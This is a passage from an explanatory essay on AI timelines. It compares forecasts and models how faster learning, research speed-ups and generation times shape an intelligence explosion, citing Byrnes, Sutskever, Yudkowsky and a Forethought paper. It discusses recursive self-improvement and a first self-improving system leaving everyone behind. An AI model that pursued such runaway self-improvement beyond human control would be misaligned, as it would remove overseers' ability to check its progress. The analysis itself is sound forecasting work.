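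Byrnes asks what could hold such a system back for long once it is doing impressive work. The commenter points to the thousandfold gap in efficiency. Closing it would take a little over six years if researchers tripled efficiency every year, but only nine months if they improved it tenfold every three months, in which case Byrnes would be roughly right. Byrnes thinks researchers would progress quickly because neuroscientists have already published some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would suddenly make sense to anyone who understood the outline.

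Both sides cite programs that play board games. Byrnes notes that getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it from there to far above human level took very little more. The commenter replies that chess and Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range, and estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to get from skilled to strongly superhuman. Finding 300 times as much hardware would be easy for a design that runs on one gaming card, but not for one that already fills a large data centre. Which side the analogy supports therefore depends on how much computation one already assumes such a design would need.

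### What the forecasts assume

The forecasts of these four people differ in what they predict as well as when:

| Forecaster | What would arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Demski | General AI that rapidly improves itself | About 50 per cent by 2029, according to Tsvi |
| Tsvi | AGI from the companies' present work | Less than 4 per cent by 2030 |
| Sutskever | A system that learns as well as a person | 5 to 20 years from late 2025 |
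| Byrnes | A new kind of AI that leads to superintelligence | Probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 |

All four are personal judgements and may change easily. Demski says his median estimate has been decades away after conversations with Tsvi and less than ten years away after conversations with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He also expects the yearly chance to fall sharply after 2030 if nothing dramatic has happened by then, because spending on computing can't keep growing as fast as it has.

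It is possible to show roughly how learning enters such a forecast. Let r be the probability that transformative AI requires a much better learner. Let a be the chance that somebody builds one within five years, and b the chance that present methods are enough within five years if no better learner is necessary. The overall probability is

p = r × a + (1 − r) × b

With r at 0.7, a at 0.2 and b at 0.6, p is 32 per cent. Someone who thinks a better learner is probably unnecessary might set r at 0.3, which raises p to 48 per cent. Someone who keeps r at 0.7 but thinks AI will help find the missing ideas might set a at 0.6, which raises p to 60 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that two people can agree that human-like learning is missing and still disagree widely about dates. Byrnes and Demski could disagree with Tsvi in this way.

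Few forecasts treat learning efficiency separately. The closest is probably the "lifetime anchor", which assumes that training a transformative system takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. It therefore assumes that the machine learns as efficiently as a child, at least per unit of computation. One commenter on Byrnes's post estimated this computation at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost about $200,000 at the time and would cost perhaps $30,000 five years later. The commenter thought that cheap computing alone would not justify putting the probability of transformative AI within ten years above about 25 per cent.

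At the same price, Byrnes's guess of a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute would cost about $13,000. If he is right about the requirements, money is no longer the obstacle, and the date depends only on when someone has the idea, which trends in computing or spending can't predict.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes several other models of AI progress, based on the amount of AI labour or on how much useful work AI does per unit of computation. Neither quantity measures how much a system learns from a given book.

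The evaluation organisation METR has a popular measure of progress called the time horizon, which is based on how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. The paper also points out that this horizon could go to infinity while a model still lacked sample efficiency and continual learning, because the tasks don't test for them. AI researcher François Chollet would object to such measures more generally, because he defines intelligence as the ability to acquire skills efficiently. By that definition, a system that needed a million examples for every skill would be unintelligent however many skills it had.

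A forecaster who extrapolates the time horizon trend is therefore predicting how well models will do work they have trained for. Whether doing that work well amounts to transformative AI depends on how much of the economy consists of it.

### One learner for every occupation

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes three views of how AI will enter a new line of work, such as industrial design. Many economists expect people to carry out a development project to adapt AI to it. Many researchers who work on language models expect AI to do that project. Byrnes says a future AI will simply learn the job, without such a project. Eight billion people have basically the same brain design, and nobody has to develop a new one when someone wants to become an industrial designer. Similarly, a person can start operating an unfamiliar robot and get much better at it within a few hours.

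One reader replied that this is not much of a disagreement. An AI might learn the job directly, or other AIs might create practice tasks and train it on them, but either way it learns the job without human effort.

Byrnes answered with the example of running a restaurant, which people learn by doing. A company training a language model for the job might have to collect emails and files from many successful restaurateurs, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. This could be slow and expensive, and the necessary records may not exist.

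How much this matters depends on how long an automated project takes. Suppose the economy has 1,000 occupations that need separate projects, and companies can run 50 projects at a time. If each project takes six months, the whole programme takes ten years. If AI cuts each project to two weeks, the programme takes about nine months. Most people would see little difference between that and a machine that learns everything by itself.

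Both kinds of learner have to wait for feedback where it is slow. But Byrnes's learner would have an advantage where feedback is quick and records are poor, as in operating an unfamiliar machine.

Learning speed may also matter less than the ability to copy what an AI has learned. Patel suggested to Sutskever that a new employee at SSI is probably worth more than they cost after about six months. If a million people each spend six months learning a job, they spend 500,000 person-years in total. A machine that learned at human speed would need six months once, and developers could then copy it. Making it a hundred times faster would cut the six months to less than two days, a small saving compared with 500,000 person-years.

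This calculation leaves out the tacit knowledge specific to each workplace, which every copy would have to learn for itself. Faster learning would save time for each copy, and may save the most in jobs that keep changing.

Patel also suggested that copies of a model working throughout the economy could pool what they learn. The model could then do every job, which he would call superintelligence in practice even if it never improved its own design. Developers can currently only partly combine what separate copies learn, so this scenario requires advances in both merging and learning.

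Sutskever accepts the idea of superintelligence as a mind that can learn every job, rather than one that already knows them all. He compares it to an extremely able 15-year-old who knows very little but is eager to start work as a doctor or a programmer. On this view, a superintelligence would go through a period of trial and error before it had its full effect on the economy. He thinks very rapid economic growth could follow, especially in countries with permissive rules, but he finds the rate hard to predict because the world is large and its parts move at different speeds.

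Such a system would also be hard to evaluate at release. Byrnes notes that a continual learner might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. A low score would show only what it had learned so far.

### How much faster research could go

Fast learning would speed up research by less than one might expect, because researchers spend only part of their time studying. If study takes up a share f of the time, making it instant multiplies their output by

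1 / (1 − f)

If f is 0.2, that is 1.25. This is Amdahl's law again, where study speeds up and everything else stays the same.

Consider a ten-week project in AI research, with two weeks for reading, three for writing code, two for analysing and writing up the results, and three for waiting while experiments run. The shares are made up, but they show how the limit works:

| What becomes instant | Weeks left | Speed-up |
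|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 |
| Reading | 8 | 1.25 |
| Reading and coding | 5 | 2 |
| Everything except the experiments | 3 | 3.3 |
| Everything else, with experiments half as long | 1.5 | 6.7 |

A superintelligence that thought infinitely fast would still do only 3.3 times as much unless it could also shorten the experiments.

The same reasoning applies to claims about how much code AI writes. If AI wrote 80 per cent of the code in this project and saved 80 per cent of the coding time, the project would take 7.6 weeks, which is only about 1.3 times as fast. The saving could be smaller if researchers had to spend time checking the code.

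Researchers can get past the limit in several ways. For example, they can start another project while they wait for an experiment, so their total output can grow by more than any single project speeds up. But AI experiments all need chips. If a company's researchers already keep its chips busy, doubling the number of ideas mostly lengthens the queue for chips.

A better learner might also need fewer experiments, as in the laboratory sciences. This is probably the most important way fast learning could help, but the formula for study time leaves it out. Halving the number of experiments would help the fast thinker in the table more than any further increase in thinking speed.

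Fast learning would also shorten the preparation needed to start research in a new specialism. An f of 0.2 leaves this out, because it covers only the study that trained researchers do during a project. Today, a company that wants to enter a new specialism has to find people who spent years preparing for it. A superintelligence could prepare in days, and the company could then run as many copies of it as its chips allowed.

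Sutskever thinks the need for computing power is easy to exaggerate. Researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, on two graphics processors. A 2017 paper introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Sutskever, none of its experiments used more than 64 graphics processors, which he thinks is equivalent to about two of today's. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had shown that it worked at larger and larger scales. He asked how a company with 50 ideas would know which one was the next transformer.

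They may both be right about different stages. Suppose a new idea has to pass a one-day test on a small model, then a one-week test on a medium one, and finally a three-month training run on a large one. Most ideas fail on the first day, after using little compute. An idea that passes every test takes about 98 days, even if nobody needs time to think between tests. A superintelligence could run thousands of the small tests at once, and might learn to predict from them how the large run will turn out. If its predictions were reliable, it could skip most of the 98 days.

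### How long a feedback loop takes

AI research differs from most other research because its results can speed up further AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, and that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. The corresponding outcome for AI is a "fizzle", in which each improvement makes the next one harder to find and progress stalls. If k is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up economic growth. If it is far above one, the first system able to improve itself quickly leaves everyone else behind.

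The reactor also shows why k alone is not enough to predict the pace. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because a small fraction of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. With the same k and no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky says he doesn't intend the comparison as an argument about AI, but it shows how much the pace depends on the length of each step.

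*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this length the generation time, and argues that most models of AI progress neglect it. They usually treat improvement as continuous, with an equation such as

dA/dt = k Aʳ

where A is a measure of AI's capability and k is now just a constant. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is above 1, it reaches infinity at a definite date, which nobody takes literally but which suggests a very sudden change.

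In one version, A is the efficiency with which AI uses its computing power, and r is equal to 1 + λ − β. λ measures how much more research gets done when there are more researchers, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress is faster than exponential only if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.3, r is 1.2 and the model predicts an explosion. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.7 and growth is slower than exponential. Researchers don't know λ or β precisely enough to reliably predict which will happen.

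Real improvements come in steps, because a better AI has to exist before it can help build the next one. No finite number of finite steps can reach infinity, so for capability to go to infinity by a definite date, the time each step takes has to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many steps to fit before then.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of this in 1985. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds four years. But if no step can be shorter than three months, the steps stop shrinking after three years and nine months. From then on, speed grows exponentially, doubling every three months and increasing sixteenfold each year.

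According to the paper, there is very likely a minimum generation time. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades to design, and a better pretraining method takes months. It takes an AI seconds to rewrite the surrounding software that gives it tools and instructions. The quickest of these improvement loops probably run out of improvements soon if the rest of the system stays the same.

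The paper therefore sketches an explosion in several phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI shortens the loop, becomes exponential again at a much faster rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

For present AI, the training run probably sets the minimum time between generations. Suppose each generation of models takes six months, two for research and four for training, and is twice as good as the last by some measure. That measure then grows fourfold a year. If a superintelligence made the research instant, each generation would take four months and the measure would grow eightfold a year. If research and training together took only one month, the measure would grow about 4,000-fold a year, assuming each generation still brought a doubling. That assumption is doubtful because developers would have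 less computing time for each generation.

Learning geometry in an afternoon would shorten only the research part of AI development. But a system that learned continually, as Sutskever and Byrnes imagine, could gain skills during use and might not need a new training run for every improvement. Each round of improvements made that way would take hours or days. If Byrnes is right that training from scratch takes a couple of weeks on a few chips, even a complete redesign would be quick. The strongest case for rapid change is therefore that better learning could remove the slow training step from AI development.

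There is already some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists cases in which AI found better methods for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, wrote code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. It describes these as minor examples of partial automation. A faster way to multiply matrices saves computing time immediately, but none of these cases shows how much sooner a company finished its next model.

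Even good measurements of the overall pace would be hard to interpret. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, the standard equation would suggest that it will eventually reach infinity, but the paper shows that the same figures also fit a curve that never does. The apparent pace also depends on the scale. Progress in computer chess looks steady in the usual rating points but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

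The paper suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for training on problems with checkable answers. A falling generation time would be a more direct warning of an explosion than a rising test score. But change could be dangerously fast even without an explosion. If AI made AI research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would bring ten years of progress at the earlier pace.
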